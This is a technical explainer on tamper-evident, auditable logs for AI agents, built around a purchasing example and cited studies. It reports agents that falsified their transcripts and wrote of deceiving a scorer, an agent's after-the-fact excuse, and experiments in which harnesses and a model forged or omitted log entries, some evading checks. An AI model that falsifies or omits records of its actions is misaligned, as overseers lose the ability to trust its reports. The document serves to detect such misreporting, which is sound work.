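The second disclosure depends on the difference between showing that two records agree and showing which came first. If the gate's record and the freight platform's record of E3 agree on the shipment and the lane, they show that both systems describe the same event. They do not show the order, because the two clocks may differ and someone could have written the gate's record afterwards. One solution is for the gate to issue an unpredictable, single-use code with each permission. If the platform refuses any booking without such a code and stores the code in its own record, the permission must have come first, even if the clocks differ. The code also needs an expiry time, or the agent could use an old permission weeks later. This solution works only if the platform cooperates. Where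 nobody can establish the order of events, the record must include a note that it shows only agreement.

The third draft, AIMS, covers how agents prove their identity and obtain permissions. It has the most institutional support, since it replaces the IETF's *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, which a working group adopted. But *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* points out that AIMS's seven minimum audit fields include the requested action but not the arguments that determine its effect, such as an email's recipient. If the manufacturer logged only these fields, the log would show that the agent asked to change an order but not by how much, so neither R1 nor R2 could be decided.

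This may be a deliberate division of labor. An earlier version, IETF (2026), recommends judging an agent's compliance from logs and other recorded evidence but leaves the criteria to each deployment, so a company that adopts the minimum fields must add whatever its own rules require. *Signed Authorization-Evidence Records for WIMSE-Authorized AI Agent Actions* (Munoz, 2026), a companion draft from a software vendor, fills part of the gap with a signed record that commits to the exact bytes of the authorized request, plus a second record for the request the software actually sent. Comparing the two would show whether the arguments changed between permission and execution, but an auditor still could not read the amount if the company kept only the hashes.

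### The dispute over logging the model's reasoning

Many models write out reasoning before they choose an action. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave this text out of the log and record only the proposed action. They argue that reasoning varies between model providers and versions, that it raises privacy and intellectual property concerns, and that a provider's contract may forbid logging it. The 2026 Singapore Consensus recommends recording the reasoning. Sharif's log can include a hash of the reasoning but not the text itself.

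Part of the disagreement is about whether the text reflects what drove the action. The July attack on Hugging Face offers some evidence that it can. The agents that falsified their transcripts also wrote that they wanted to deceive the scorer. It would be odd for an agent to invent such an incriminating motive, and their actions fit the plan they had stated.

The same incident is a reason to be cautious about an agent's recorded reasoning, because an agent that falsifies a command's output for a reader could also write harmless-looking reasoning. Explanations that a model writes after the event are even weaker evidence, as shown by the Replit agent's claim that it panicked.

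Transcripts alone cannot show that a stated reason caused an action. A model's written reasoning can influence the action because the model reads it when producing the tool call, but the reasoning may omit other influences. To find out whether the carrier's delay notice caused E3, the manufacturer could rerun the agent several times with and without the notice and compare how often it changes the route. This would require the saved inputs and the same model version, which is another reason to record the provenance of context and code.

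The manufacturer can check all four of its rules without a record of the agent's reasoning, because none of them depends on the agent's motive. That record would, however, help an investigation into why the agent keeps choosing expensive lanes. Where its contract allows, the manufacturer could keep the reasoning outside the main record, with tighter access. It should never count the reasoning as proof that a buyer approved something or that an order went through.

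### Keeping sensitive content apart from the log

Besides reasoning, a record of an order change may include other sensitive material, such as a negotiated price, a buyer's name or an email from a supplier's employee. The manufacturer may have to show supplier A the record of E2 without revealing what it pays supplier B.

Bindschaedler and colleagues split each record into a payload and a short log entry. The payload holds the eight fields in full, and the software encrypts it and stores it separately. The log entry holds only the event's number, the time, the tool's name, the identity of the recorder, the hash of the previous entry and a hash of the payload. Anyone can check the entries without reading the payloads. The manufacturer's rule checker still needs the decryption keys, because the amounts and the goods class are encrypted.

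Each payload has its own key. The software starts from one master secret and uses HKDF, a standard function for deriving keys from other keys, in two steps:

1. From the master secret and the number of a batch of events, it derives a batch key.
2. From the batch key and an event's identifier, it derives the key for that event.

Derivation works in only one direction, so someone with the key for E2 cannot calculate the batch key or the key for E5. To disclose E2, the manufacturer gives Supplier A the entry, its encrypted payload and its key. Supplier A decrypts the payload, computes its hash and compares it with the hash in the entry. If the hashes match, the payload is the one committed to in the log.

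This arrangement assumes that the company cooperates. If a court orders it to hand over a batch key, the recipient can derive every event key in that batch. Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest future work on proofs that would show an event met a rule but not reveal its contents.

Selective disclosure can also mislead. Suppose an auditor is checking R2 and the manufacturer discloses only E1 and E4. These total €35,000, which is within the €50,000 limit, but E2 added another €19,000 to the same supplier's orders. The unencrypted entries would show that the agent used the order tool on Tuesday, but not for which supplier. When a rule adds up several events, the auditor should therefore ask for every order change in the period.

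A company can also erase an encrypted payload by destroying the only key to it. Nobody can then read the payload, and the log entry with its hash can stay unchanged. Deleting the event's key is not enough, however, because anyone with the batch key can derive it again. Bindschaedler and colleagues therefore say that the company must destroy or replace the batch key material. By the same logic, it must also destroy the master secret, which can regenerate the batch key. Their main tests used batches of 100 events, so erasing one event this way would make the other 99 unreadable unless the company encrypted them again first. A company that expects many erasure requests would do better to generate a random key for each event, so that it can destroy one without affecting the rest.

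Sharif proposes replacing the erased record with a "tombstone", which keeps the identifier, the time and the original record's hash but drops the content. The next record's hash no longer matches the altered one, so the checking software has to accept the stored hash instead. But someone could then hide E2 by replacing it with a tombstone that cites a privacy request, and the log would pass the check. The company would therefore need separate, signed evidence that an authorized person had approved each deletion. Encrypted payloads avoid this problem, because erasing one leaves the log entry unchanged.

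Both methods leave a hash behind, and a hash of predictable content can reveal that content. An outsider who knows everything in a record except a quantity between 1 and 10,000 can hash every possibility in well under a second and see which one matches. Adding a long random value to the content before hashing, and destroying that value along with the key, prevents this. The unencrypted time and tool name also remain, and may still point to a particular person's work. Bindschaedler and colleagues say that whether destroying keys satisfies the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, depends on the jurisdiction, on how easily someone could link the remaining data to a person, and on the company's retention policy.

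## How does a later change to the log become visible?

Someone at the manufacturer might want to change the record of E2. Together, E1, E2 and E4 added €54,000 to supplier A's orders in four days, and R2 allows only €50,000 without approval. If E2 read €9,000 instead of €19,000, the total would fall to €44,000 and the log would show no breach. In an ordinary text file, this edit takes a few seconds and may leave no trace. Several cryptographic methods, most of them more than fifteen years old, can expose it. They differ mainly in how much control over the log the editor can have before the method fails.

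### Chaining E1 to E4

The table shows the manufacturer's four records as a hash chain, with invented four-character hashes. A real hash from SHA-256, a standard hash function, is 32 bytes long and usually written as 64 characters.

| Record | Content | Stored hash of previous record | Hash of this record |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| E1 | Supplier A, €18,000 | None | 3fa1 |
| E2 | Supplier A, €19,000 | 3fa1 | 92c7 |
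| E3 | Re-route, €3,200 | 92c7 | d04e |
| E4 | Supplier A, €17,000 | d04e | 68b5 |

To check the log, a program computes the hash of E1 and compares it with the hash stored in E2. It then does the same for E2 and E3, and so on to the end. In Sharif's draft format, the rule is:

prev_hash(N) = SHA-256(JCS(record N−1))

JCS, the JSON Canonicalization Scheme, writes structured data in a fixed way, so the same content always produces the same bytes. Without it, two programs could write the fields of E1 in different orders and get different hashes, and the check would raise a false alarm. Bindschaedler and colleagues instead use a binary format called deterministic CBOR, because they consider JSON prone to ambiguities in numbers and special characters. Either format works if the writer and the checker use the same one.

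Suppose someone changes the amount in E2 from €19,000 to €9,000. The program computes a new hash for E2, say 1b7d, but E3 still holds 92c7, so the check fails between E2 and E3. The link between E3 and E4 still passes because E3 has not changed. The failure shows where the mismatch is, but a hash cannot reveal the original amount. To recover it, the manufacturer needs a backup or the ERP system's change history.

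The same check detects if someone deletes E2 or swaps it with E3. It does not detect a change to E4, because no later record holds E4's hash. It also does not detect the removal of E4, because E1 to E3 form a valid chain without it.

Sharif's draft has a bigger gap of this kind. It starts a new chain for each session of an agent's work, and the first record of a session has no previous hash. Someone could therefore delete a whole session, and every remaining hash would still match.

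### Rewriting the whole chain

Whoever edits E2 can also repair the chain:

1. Change the amount in E2 to €9,000 and compute the new hash, 1b7d.
2. Replace 92c7 with 1b7d in E3. This changes E3's own hash, say to 70e2.
3. Replace d04e with 70e2 in E4. This changes E4's hash, say to c913.

Every link now passes the check. The editor needs only write access to the file, because the hash function is public. Rebuilding a chain of 10,000 records would take about half a second at the speed of Bindschaedler and colleagues' prototype.

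The one remaining difference is the head of the chain (the hash of the last record), which is now c913 instead of 68b5. Anyone who wrote down 68b5 on Thursday evening can detect the change, but someone who first sees the log a week later cannot.

*BioFirewall* (2026), a paper on software that screens the work of AI agents that write genomes, acknowledges this weakness in its own log. In the current release, the same administrator controls the log and the program that checks it, and could cut the log short or rewrite it from any point. The chain therefore catches accidental damage and tampering by people with less access, but catching tampering by the administrator requires someone else to hold the head hash.

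The software also accepts a record count kept outside the log. Suppose an outsider holds the note "4 records, 68b5". Once the log has grown to 60 records, a checker knows from the count to compare 68b5 with the hash of the fourth record. If the log has only three records, at least one is missing.

Brian Kuan uses the same two numbers with halo-record, his open-source package for logging agents' actions. According to Help Net Security's *Halo-record*, a witness outside the operator's control should store the numbers periodically. If the manufacturer ran the witness itself, the result might reassure its managers but would prove nothing to supplier A.

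### Signatures and keys that change

A digital signature on each record, optional in Sharif's draft, stops anyone without the agent's private key from rewriting the log. The software hashes the finished record, signs the hash with that key and adds the signature to the record. The next record's hash then covers the signature too. A clerk who has access to the log file but not the key cannot produce a valid signature for an E2 of €9,000.

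But the harness needs the key to sign new records, so whoever controls the harness can sign the altered ones too. Signatures are still useful against the manufacturer if supplier A has kept a copy. If supplier A holds a signed E2 for €19,000 and the manufacturer later produces a signed E2 for €9,000, someone with the key must have signed both. Without signatures, the manufacturer could claim that supplier A had invented its copy.

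In the late 1990s, cryptographers proposed continually replacing the key and erasing the old ones, to protect old records even after an intruder had stolen the key. Bellare and Yee (2001; first version 1998) applied such keys to access logs that have to survive a break-in. Schneier and Kelsey (1999) described a complete logging scheme in *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics*. The details are in an earlier version, *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*.

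In this scheme, the logging machine and a separate trusted machine begin with a shared secret key, A₁. (The trusted machine might belong to the manufacturer's auditor.) For record number j, the logging machine does the following:

1. It encrypts the record and adds it to the hash chain: Yⱼ = H(Yⱼ₋₁, encrypted record j).
2. It computes Zⱼ = MAC(Aⱼ, Yⱼ). A MAC, or message authentication code, is a check value that only someone with the secret key can compute.
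3. It hashes the key to get the next one, Aⱼ₊₁ = H(Aⱼ), and erases Aⱼ.

Suppose an intruder takes over the harness on Thursday morning, after E3 but before E4, and finds the key A₄. Since nobody can run a hash function backwards, the intruder cannot compute A₂ and so cannot produce a valid check value for a changed E2. The intruder can delete E2, but the trusted machine can compute every key from A₁ and will detect the gap when it next receives the log.

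E4 has no such protection, because the intruder holds its key and can write anything into it. Schneier and Kelsey state that no security measure can protect records written after a takeover. Even E3 is exposed if the intruder takes over just before the machine erases A₃.

The scheme also makes it possible to detect missing records at the end of a log. When the logging machine closes a log, it writes a final record and erases the last key, so an intruder who arrives later cannot cut off the last few records and forge an earlier closing record. The logging machine also registers each new log with the trusted machine, so the intruder cannot pretend that the log never existed.

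The trusted machine can compute every key, so its operator could also forge any record. In *Logcrypt*, Holt and Seamons (2005) used public-key cryptography so that someone can check a log without holding a secret that would let them forge it.

Both schemes assume that the logging machine works as specified until the break-in and erases its old keys. A manufacturer that planned to deceive supplier A could keep a copy of A₁. Changing keys therefore protects the manufacturer against intruders much better than it protects supplier A against the manufacturer.

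Schneier and Kelsey also say their method is worthwhile only if the logging machine lacks a constant, reliable connection to the trusted one. Otherwise, the logging machine could send each record to the trusted machine immediately. The manufacturer's harness has to be online to reach the ERP system, so sending copies will usually be simpler.

### Proving that E3 is in the log

With a hash chain, the carrier would need E3 and every later record up to the saved head to confirm that the manufacturer's log contains E3 as the carrier remembers it. A Merkle tree makes this check much more efficient by hashing the records in pairs, then hashing the results in pairs, until a single hash is left at the top. transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures* explains the method with a tree of four records, the same number as in the manufacturer's log. In the drawing below, H is the hash function and ‖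 means that one value follows the other.

```
              root = H(P ‖ Q)
             /               \
      P = H(a ‖ b)       Q = H(c ‖ d)
       /       \          /       \
   a = H(E1) b = H(E2) c = H(E3) d = H(E4)
```

If someone changes E2, then b, P and the root change, while the other hashes stay the same.

The carrier must already have the root from a source it trusts. The manufacturer sends it E3 and the two hashes d and P, and the carrier does three calculations:

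1. It hashes E3 to get c.
2. It hashes c and d together to get Q.
3. It hashes P and Q together and compares the result with the root.

If the two match, E3 is in the log exactly as the manufacturer has shown it. To show a different record without being detected, the manufacturer would need one that produces the same root, and no one knows a practical way to find one with SHA-256. The carrier sees only two hashes in place of the other three records.

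The hashes d and P are an inclusion proof. Such a proof needs one hash for each level of the tree, and each extra level doubles the number of records the tree can hold. Twenty levels can hold 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 records, so a proof in a log of about a million records needs 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes.

Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, tested a tree-based log with 80 million events. Their prototype could prove in about 3,100 bytes that the log contained a given event. A tree of that size needs only 27 hashes per proof, but the prototype's proofs were larger because its tree also carried labels for searching. A hash chain would have needed 40 million hashes on average, or about 800 megabytes.

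The manufacturer's log is tiny by comparison, and Crosby and Wallach accept that hash chains can work at low volumes or where every auditor receives every event. For the manufacturer, the main advantage of a tree is that supplier A and the carrier can each check their own records without seeing anyone else's.

The search labels could also help an auditor. In a method that Crosby and Wallach call Merkle aggregation, each record has a label, and each hash higher up also covers a summary of the labels below it. Suppose the label is the size of an order increase and the summary is the larger of two values. P then gets a label of €19,000 from E1 and E2, Q gets €17,000 from E4, and the root gets €19,000. If audits have confirmed that the software combined the labels correctly, an auditor can tell from the root's label alone that no increase in the log exceeds R1's limit of €20,000. The label does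 not cover E5, which is missing from the log.

For R2, the labels could be supplier names. An auditor could then ask for every record about supplier A and confirm from the labels that the manufacturer had not left one out. This would stop the manufacturer from disclosing E1 and E4 but withholding E2. However, if the harness labels E2 with the wrong supplier, the proof will still be valid even though the list is incomplete.

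### Proving that the log has only grown

An inclusion proof covers only one version of the log. Supplier A may have saved the root on Wednesday, after E3, and received a new one on Thursday, after E4. It then needs a consistency proof, which shows that Thursday's log is Wednesday's log with a record added and the older records unaltered.

Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites, uses trees of this kind. In its format, the two roots are:

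- Wednesday: H(P ‖ c)
- Thursday: H(P ‖ H(c ‖ d))

The manufacturer sends P, c and d. Supplier A uses them to compute both roots and compares the results with the two it holds. If someone changed E2 on Thursday before the new root was ready, Thursday's root would depend on a new value of P, while Wednesday's would depend on the old one. No single set of three hashes would then produce both roots, so the manufacturer could not supply a valid proof.

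Crosby and Wallach's tree works in almost the same way. According to a code comment by NORDUnet (2014), the network operator for Nordic universities, the two designs differ only in how they treat a tree that isn't full, such as Wednesday's with its three records. Like inclusion proofs, these proofs grow with the number of levels in the tree, whereas an auditor of a hash chain has to process every record added between the two dates.

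The proofs reveal a change only if someone asks for them. Crosby and Wallach point out that a log's owner who knows that nobody will ever check a particular root can alter the records it covers. But an auditor doesn't have to check every root. If every root has some chance of being checked, an owner who tampers regularly will almost certainly be caught eventually.

Users and auditors can also divide the work. In its description of such logs, Google says that every user should make quick checks, but it expects only a few dedicated auditors to perform a full audit, which requires the whole dataset. For example, Supplier A could check its own orders, while the manufacturer's external auditor downloads the entire log.

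Even regular checks can miss a fork, in which the owner keeps two versions of the log. The manufacturer could show supplier A a log in which E2 is €19,000 and show its insurer one in which E2 is €9,000. Both versions are internally valid, and if the manufacturer adds the same later records to each, both readers will continue to receive valid proofs.

The two readers can detect the fork only by comparing roots. Crosby and Wallach suggest that users send the roots they receive to several auditors, at least one of whom must be honest. Alternatively, the owner can publish each root where everyone sees the same version, such as in a newspaper.

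### Where to deposit the hash

An anchor puts this idea into practice, and there are several places to deposit the head or root.

A timestamping service receives a hash and returns a signed statement of when the hash arrived. A transparency log adds the hash to a Merkle tree that outsiders can audit. A witness keeps the head and the record count. A public blockchain is a ledger that anyone can read and many computers maintain, so no single operator should be able to rewrite it. The cost ratings in the table come from Bindschaedler and colleagues, except the witness's rating.

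| Place | Whom or what a checker must trust | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The manufacturer's own server | The manufacturer | None |
| Signed hash sent to the other side | The holder of the signing key | Negligible |
| Timestamping service | The service's operator | Low |
| Transparency log | The log's operator | Low |
| Outside witness | The witness | Little storage, plus any fee |
| Public blockchain | That the network keeps running and does not reverse old entries | Medium |

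*A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026), which proposes blockchain anchors for agents' records, makes the same point about the first row. An append-only log may reveal tampering, but if the operator runs it, a checker still has to trust the operator.

*A Black Box for Agentic Processes* describes the result of anchoring as a proof of existence and integrity. But a timestamp shows only that a certain hash existed at a given time, not that it was the only one. The manufacturer could obtain timestamps for two versions of its log on the same evening and later present whichever suited it. It could do the same on a blockchain if it could post the second version under another name.

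To prevent this, Bindschaedler and colleagues propose a scheme in which each logger announces in advance which blockchain account it will use, and the deposits are numbered. If two deposits from that account have the same number, the earlier one counts and the later one is evidence of misconduct. A witness or timestamping service could enforce a similar rule by accepting only one hash per period from each customer.

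Bindschaedler and colleagues argue that only a public blockchain lets the two sides avoid agreeing beforehand on whom to trust. This is largely true of the options they compare, but the two sides still have to know which account belongs to the manufacturer. The comparison also leaves out Crosby and Wallach's newspaper option, which doesn't need an agreed intermediary either.

This matters little in practice for most companies. The manufacturer and supplier A already have a contract and could name a timestamping service or witness in it. Bindschaedler and colleagues say that such an arrangement may be cheaper and simpler for two parties who know each other, and recommend the blockchain for those who have not agreed on a neutral party. One such case would be a claim by an injured stranger who has no contract with the manufacturer.

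Two companies can also anchor each other's logs. Schneier and Kelsey describe how two logging machines can exchange the current values of their hash chains and record them in their own logs. The manufacturer could send its head hash with every order change, and supplier A could return its own with each confirmation. Rewriting E2 would then produce a hash chain that conflicts with a value in supplier A's log. This takes almost no extra work, but it would not help the insurer if the two companies colluded.

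Someone also has to keep the log, wherever the hash is stored. If the manufacturer loses its records and no one else has a copy, the anchor proves only that a log once existed.

### How often to anchor, and at what price

An anchor protects only the records it covers. Until the next anchor is deposited, anyone who controls the log can rewrite any records added since the last one without contradicting an anchor. More frequent deposits shorten this period but require more resources.

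Bindschaedler and colleagues collect records into batches, build a Merkle tree for each batch and deposit one hash per batch. If Mₜ is the root of batch t, the deposited value is:

Rₜ = H(Mₜ ‖ Rₜ₋₁)

Each deposit therefore depends on the one before it. If someone deletes a whole batch, the next one no longer matches, whereas the separate chains in Sharif's draft would not reveal the deletion. The deposit contains only hashes, with no information about orders or prices.

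To estimate the cost, they made 100 deposits on a test version of Base, a network that runs on top of the Ethereum blockchain and charges much lower fees. They measured the computing work for each deposit and multiplied it by assumed prices. The table shows the projected cost of anchoring 100,000 events and the exposed period if the agent takes one action per second.

| Events per batch | Exposed period | Ethereum itself | Cheaper network |
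| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 10 seconds | $68,850 | $22.95 |
| 100 | 100 seconds | $6,885 | $2.30 |
| 1,000 | About 17 minutes | $689 | $0.23 |

These figures are projections that assume a price of $2,500 per ether, Ethereum's currency, and fees vary widely. The cheaper networks often depend on a single operator to put transactions in order. If that operator fails, deposits may arrive late, though users can usually submit them directly through Ethereum.

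The manufacturer should anchor its log at fixed time intervals rather than after a set number of events. Its agent logged four actions in a week, so a batch of 100 would take about 25 weeks to fill, and the change to E2 could stay invisible until then. At the projected prices, the cheaper network would cost about $0.84 a year for daily deposits or about $20 a year for hourly ones. Daily deposits on Ethereum itself would cost about $2,500 a year.

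Bindschaedler and colleagues also warn that an operator may delay a deposit on purpose. For example, if the purchasing team realizes on Thursday afternoon that E4 has broken R2, and can postpone that evening's anchor until Monday, it has the weekend to change E2. The schedule should therefore be fixed in advance, and someone outside the team should treat a late deposit as a warning sign.

### Tests of the Flight Recorder

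Bindschaedler and colleagues tested five versions of their prototype, the Agent Flight Recorder. The first was a plain log, and each later version added one layer, in this order: the eight-field format, the hash chain, the Merkle tree and the anchor. Most of the workloads were synthetic. A program generated up to 10,000 tool calls of eight kinds, such as database queries and requests for approval. The researchers repeated the speed test 30 times on one computer.

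| Version | Median time per event | Storage per event |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain log | 20 microseconds | 272 bytes |
| Eight-field format | 6 microseconds | 476 bytes |
| With hash chain | 48 microseconds | 477 bytes |
| With Merkle tree | 49 microseconds | 512 bytes |
| With anchoring | 48 microseconds | 512 bytes |

In the researchers' measurements, the full system took about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event, which is about 27 microseconds and 240 bytes more than the plain log. Their summary says that the system "adds" 48 microseconds and 512 bytes, but those are the totals. Either delay is negligible beside a call to an ERP system, which takes milliseconds at least.

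The slowest one percent of events took about 30 milliseconds, because the software prepared and signed a deposit after every 100th event. That time excludes sending the deposit over the network, which the researchers say a company could do in the background. When they replayed five real sessions of a coding agent, the software added about 14 microseconds per event, but the sessions contained only 38 events in total and no approvals.

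The tampering test used a log of 10,000 events, with attacks at ten positions, including the last two. The attacks edited, deleted or reordered records, or created a fork. The table shows how many of the ten attacks of each kind the software detected.

| Attack | Hash chain | With Merkle tree | With anchoring |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Edit | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| Deletion | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| Reordering | 10 | 10 | 10 |
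| Fork | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The bare chain did not reveal edits to the last record or its deletion, just as it would not for E4. The version with a Merkle tree revealed both because the software had already stored a hash of that record when it completed the batch. But the test had no unfinished batch, since its 10,000 events filled exactly 100 batches of 100. In normal use, the newest records are often in an unfinished batch, which the tree does not yet cover.

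The edits in this test must also have left the later hashes unchanged, because an attacker who recomputed the chain, as in the rewriting of E2, would have passed the chain's check at every position. The nine-out-of-ten result therefore measures protection against an editor who is careless or has limited access. Only the anchored version would protect against an owner who recomputes everything, including the Merkle trees.

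Only the anchored version detected the forks. The researchers recorded and anchored one branch, recorded a second through a separate logger, and compared the second branch's roots with the anchored ones. They did not test timestamping services or signed hashes in the same way, so the result shows that an outside copy is useful but not that the copy has to be on a blockchain.

The test also depended on the anchored branch being the true one. If the manufacturer wrote €9,000 into E2 before Tuesday's deposit and anchored that version, every check would pass, and the true record would fail to match.

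## Who should write the log, and who should keep it?

An anchor cannot reveal an amount that was already false when it was logged, or an action that the harness never recorded, such as E5. To find either fault, the manufacturer needs a record from a writer that neither the agent nor its team controls.

### Why the agent's own log cannot show that it complied

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* proves this for missing records. Suppose the manufacturer claims that every order increase above €20,000 in the week had a buyer's prior approval. The proof needs two assumptions and a definition:

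- The agent and the team that runs it write the agent's log and may sign it. They can leave out an action, but they never record one that did not happen.
- An independent writer, such as a mail gateway that another team runs, accurately records everything that passes through it. The agent and its team cannot alter or forge those records.
- A rule for judging the claim is sound if it returns "supported" only when the claim is true and "contradicted" only when it is false. In any other case it returns "undecidable".

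The proof then compares the two possible weeks described earlier, one that complies and one that adds an unlogged violation. A rule that uses only the agent's log must return the same verdict for both. "Supported" would be wrong for the second week and "contradicted" would be wrong for the first, so a sound rule can only return "undecidable".

Adding independent records does not help if they would look the same whether or not the violation occurred. For example, a complete archive of the agent's emails would not reveal a change the agent made directly in the ERP system.

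Contradicting the claim takes less evidence than supporting it. One unapproved increase is enough, if the record of approvals is complete for the period when a buyer could have approved that increase.

The assumption that the agent's side never invents a record is optimistic, since OpenAI's test agents falsified parts of their transcripts. Without that assumption, an auditor can infer even less from the log, because the same entries are consistent with more possible histories if the agent can also invent records. An auditor who finds a breach in the agent's log should therefore confirm in another system that the action took place.

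### What the Hearsay study found in agents' own records

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, examined how far this problem affects current software and whether a careful reader can get around it. They first searched the source code of sixteen agent frameworks, most of them for writing software, looking for a record that an outsider could check without trusting the program that wrote it. They found none. Thirteen frameworks kept nothing of the kind, and the other three kept an append-only log that the framework itself wrote.

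A language model did this reading and had to quote a file and line for every verdict. A model from another company agreed on fifteen of the sixteen frameworks and also found none that qualified. No person re-judged these particular verdicts, and the sample excluded products without public source code, such as Anthropic's Claude Code. A commercial purchasing product might do better, but a buyer should ask before assuming so.

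The researchers then gave one harness, aider, a hash chain over its own record and made it write falsely. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply. In another 14 it added a sentence, which the model had never written, claiming that every test had passed. The hash chain verified on all 28 runs. (These are the 28 omissions and fabrications that *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* cites.)

In the main experiments, five harnesses each ran fourteen short programming tasks twice, using Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. Three language models then read the records, one record at a time. They named the fault in 74% to 91% of runs but were much worse at judging their own evidence. Each model overstated the share of its citations that rested on something other than the agent's own words, by between 18 and 55 percentage points.

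To test whether readers notice tampering, the researchers copied 115 records and, in each copy, removed an entry, rewrote one, or added an event that never happened. They refined the changes until a strong model that saw both versions side by side could not reliably pick the altered one.

| Reader | Altered copies called altered | Clean originals called altered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
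| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 85% | 42% |
| People (majority of three) | 37% | 10% |

Claude performed best overall but still missed half of the alterations. Gemini caught more, but only by flagging so many records that it wrongly marked two in five clean ones as altered.

Omissions were particularly hard to spot. When the researchers asked Claude directly whether aider's records were faithful, it answered no for 7 of the 14 with a missing reply and for 5 of 13 faithful ones. DeepSeek answered no for 8 of the 14 with a missing reply and for 11 of 14 faithful ones. Neither model could tell the two kinds apart. A company that has a model review its agent's log should not take a clean verdict as evidence that the log is complete.

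### A ledger outside the harness

A harness can leave things out of its log, but it still has to call the model and act on its surroundings. Dai and colleagues added separate logging at both points. A proxy, a program through which all of the harness's traffic had to pass, logged each request to the model and each reply. A recorder logged the processes that the harness started and the files that it changed. Both wrote to a ledger outside the harness.

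Two mechanical checks compared this ledger with the harness's record. The first listed everything in the ledger that was missing from the record, which exposes omissions. The second listed everything in the record that was missing from the ledger, which exposes fabrications and rewrites. Together, the two checks found every falsehood in the 28 false aider runs.

The most demanding test used 84 new runs of three harnesses with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The researchers set all the comparison rules before the first run, and the checks had access to only one copy of each record.

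| Alteration | Found |
| --- | --- |
| Added entry | 19 of 19 |
| Rewritten entry | 16 of 17 |
| Removed entry | 29 of 30 |
| Total | 64 of 66 |

The reverse check raised no false alarms on the 84 clean records. Its rules were still strict enough to catch mismatches. When the researchers compared clean records with the ledger of a different task, the check flagged every one.

An earlier test on 115 altered records found 109 of the alterations, but the number of false alarms depended heavily on preparation. Harnesses legitimately write some entries that never pass through the model, so the rules need a list of these exemptions. With only the exemptions the researchers had named beforehand, the check flagged 37 of the 115 clean records. After they read the records and extended the list, it flagged one. A company that sets up such a comparison should expect a trial period in which most of the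 differences are harmless.

The checks also found a fault that nobody had planted. In the GPT-5.5 runs, SWE-agent, a widely used research harness, did not record 37 of the model's 412 tool calls. The gaps affected 19 of its 28 runs. SWE-agent accepts only one call per reply, and 21 of the missing calls came in replies that contained several. Another 14 had an argument that SWE-agent does not accept. It reported each rejection to the model but saved neither the rejected reply nor the rejection. The other two missing calls are unexplained.

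The rejected calls never ran, so the missing records are mostly of attempts. These can still matter, because a refused increase may be the only sign that the agent later split an order to get around R1.

### A harness that also lies to the model

If the harness also sends the model false information, a log of the traffic between them will record it as a genuine message. Dai and colleagues created this situation by intercepting the output of a failed software test and replacing it with a pass before either the model or the log received it.

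The lie took effect in 11 of 14 runs, and each time the log of model traffic contained the false result. The recorder on the other side had stored the exit code, the number a program returns when it finishes, which still showed that the test had failed. Comparing the exit codes with the log exposed the lie in all 11 runs and produced no false alarms in 14 honest runs.

In two of these runs, the software fault also remained at the end. Claude correctly reported both faults as unfixed when it read only the harness's record, but reported them as fixed when it was also given the ledger. Two cases prove little, but they are a reason to compare the records mechanically first and give a reader only the differences.

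The same deception could happen in purchasing. A faulty order tool could report to the agent that the ERP system had recorded an order for 1,300 units when it had recorded 13,000. The harness's log and the model provider's copy of the conversation would both show 1,300. Someone could find the error only by checking the ERP system or asking the supplier.

### What the study leaves open

To test the checks, the researchers gave a model the rules, the exemptions and the ledger, and asked it to add a false entry to each of 100 records. The 65 attempts with newly written text all failed, but the 35 that repeated a genuine sentence from the same record all passed, because the check tested only whether the sentence had ever crossed the boundary. A stricter rule, under which each genuine message can support only one entry, caught all 50 attempts in the second round but also flagged 2 of 21 clean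 records from one harness.

Both alterations that the checks missed in the GPT-5.5 test came from the same harness. One changed "failed" to "passed" in the last output of a run, which the harness never sent back to the model. The process recorder would have the exit code for such an output but not its text.

The tasks were programming jobs of at most seven minutes, and none involved orders, suppliers or several companies. The researchers also ran the ledger themselves, so the results assume an honest operator. The main finding should still apply to purchasing, because it depends on who writes the records, not what they are about. The detection rates may not apply, since an order change can pass through more systems than a command on one machine.

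### Second writers in purchasing

The manufacturer does not have to build a ledger for order changes, because other systems already record them.

The ERP system's change history records the account, time, and old and new quantities for each change. It counts as a second writer only if the team that runs the agent cannot administer the ERP system. The supplier's order acknowledgement confirms the quantity, price and date the supplier has accepted. It shows what reached the supplier, but not who at the manufacturer ordered it. The carrier's messages show which lane a shipment took, whereas the agent's log shows only which lane the agent requested.

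These outside parties have their own interests. Supplier B earns more from a larger order, so an acknowledgement it sent on Friday is better evidence than one it produces months later in a dispute.

*Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes a more formal version of the acknowledgement. The service that receives an agent's call signs a receipt with its own key, encrypts it so that only the agent's owner can read it, and publishes it in a transparency log. The agent presents a signed authorization token containing the owner's encryption key with each call, so an intruder cannot redirect the receipts by substituting another key. Neither the agent nor the company operating it can forge a receipt, because neither holds the service's signing key.

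The receipt contains only hashes of the request and the response, so the manufacturer would still have to keep the order itself to check an amount. Figuera also names three limits: an action that reaches no participating service produces no receipt, a service may collude with the agent's operator, and services currently have no reason to issue receipts. The last limit may be less serious in purchasing, because suppliers that already send acknowledgements would only have to sign them. Many small suppliers would need software to do this, however.

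Some actions, such as approvals and delegations, never reach a supplier or carrier. Nian and colleagues count these among the actions an audit has to cover. To record them, the manufacturer needs a separate approval system that logs each buyer's decision directly, without relying on the agent's account of it.

### Reconciling the week

*Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) gives a test that compares the changes observed between the start and end of a run with the actions that the log records as approved and successfully executed. The log passes if both contain the same operations on the same targets, the same number of times.

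A change without a log record suggests an omission, while a log record without a change may be a forgery or an action that failed unnoticed. If the agent had permission to change one order but changed another, one log record and one change would be left unmatched. Counting the items also closes the gap that the forger in the Hearsay study found, because one ERP entry cannot be used to confirm two log records.

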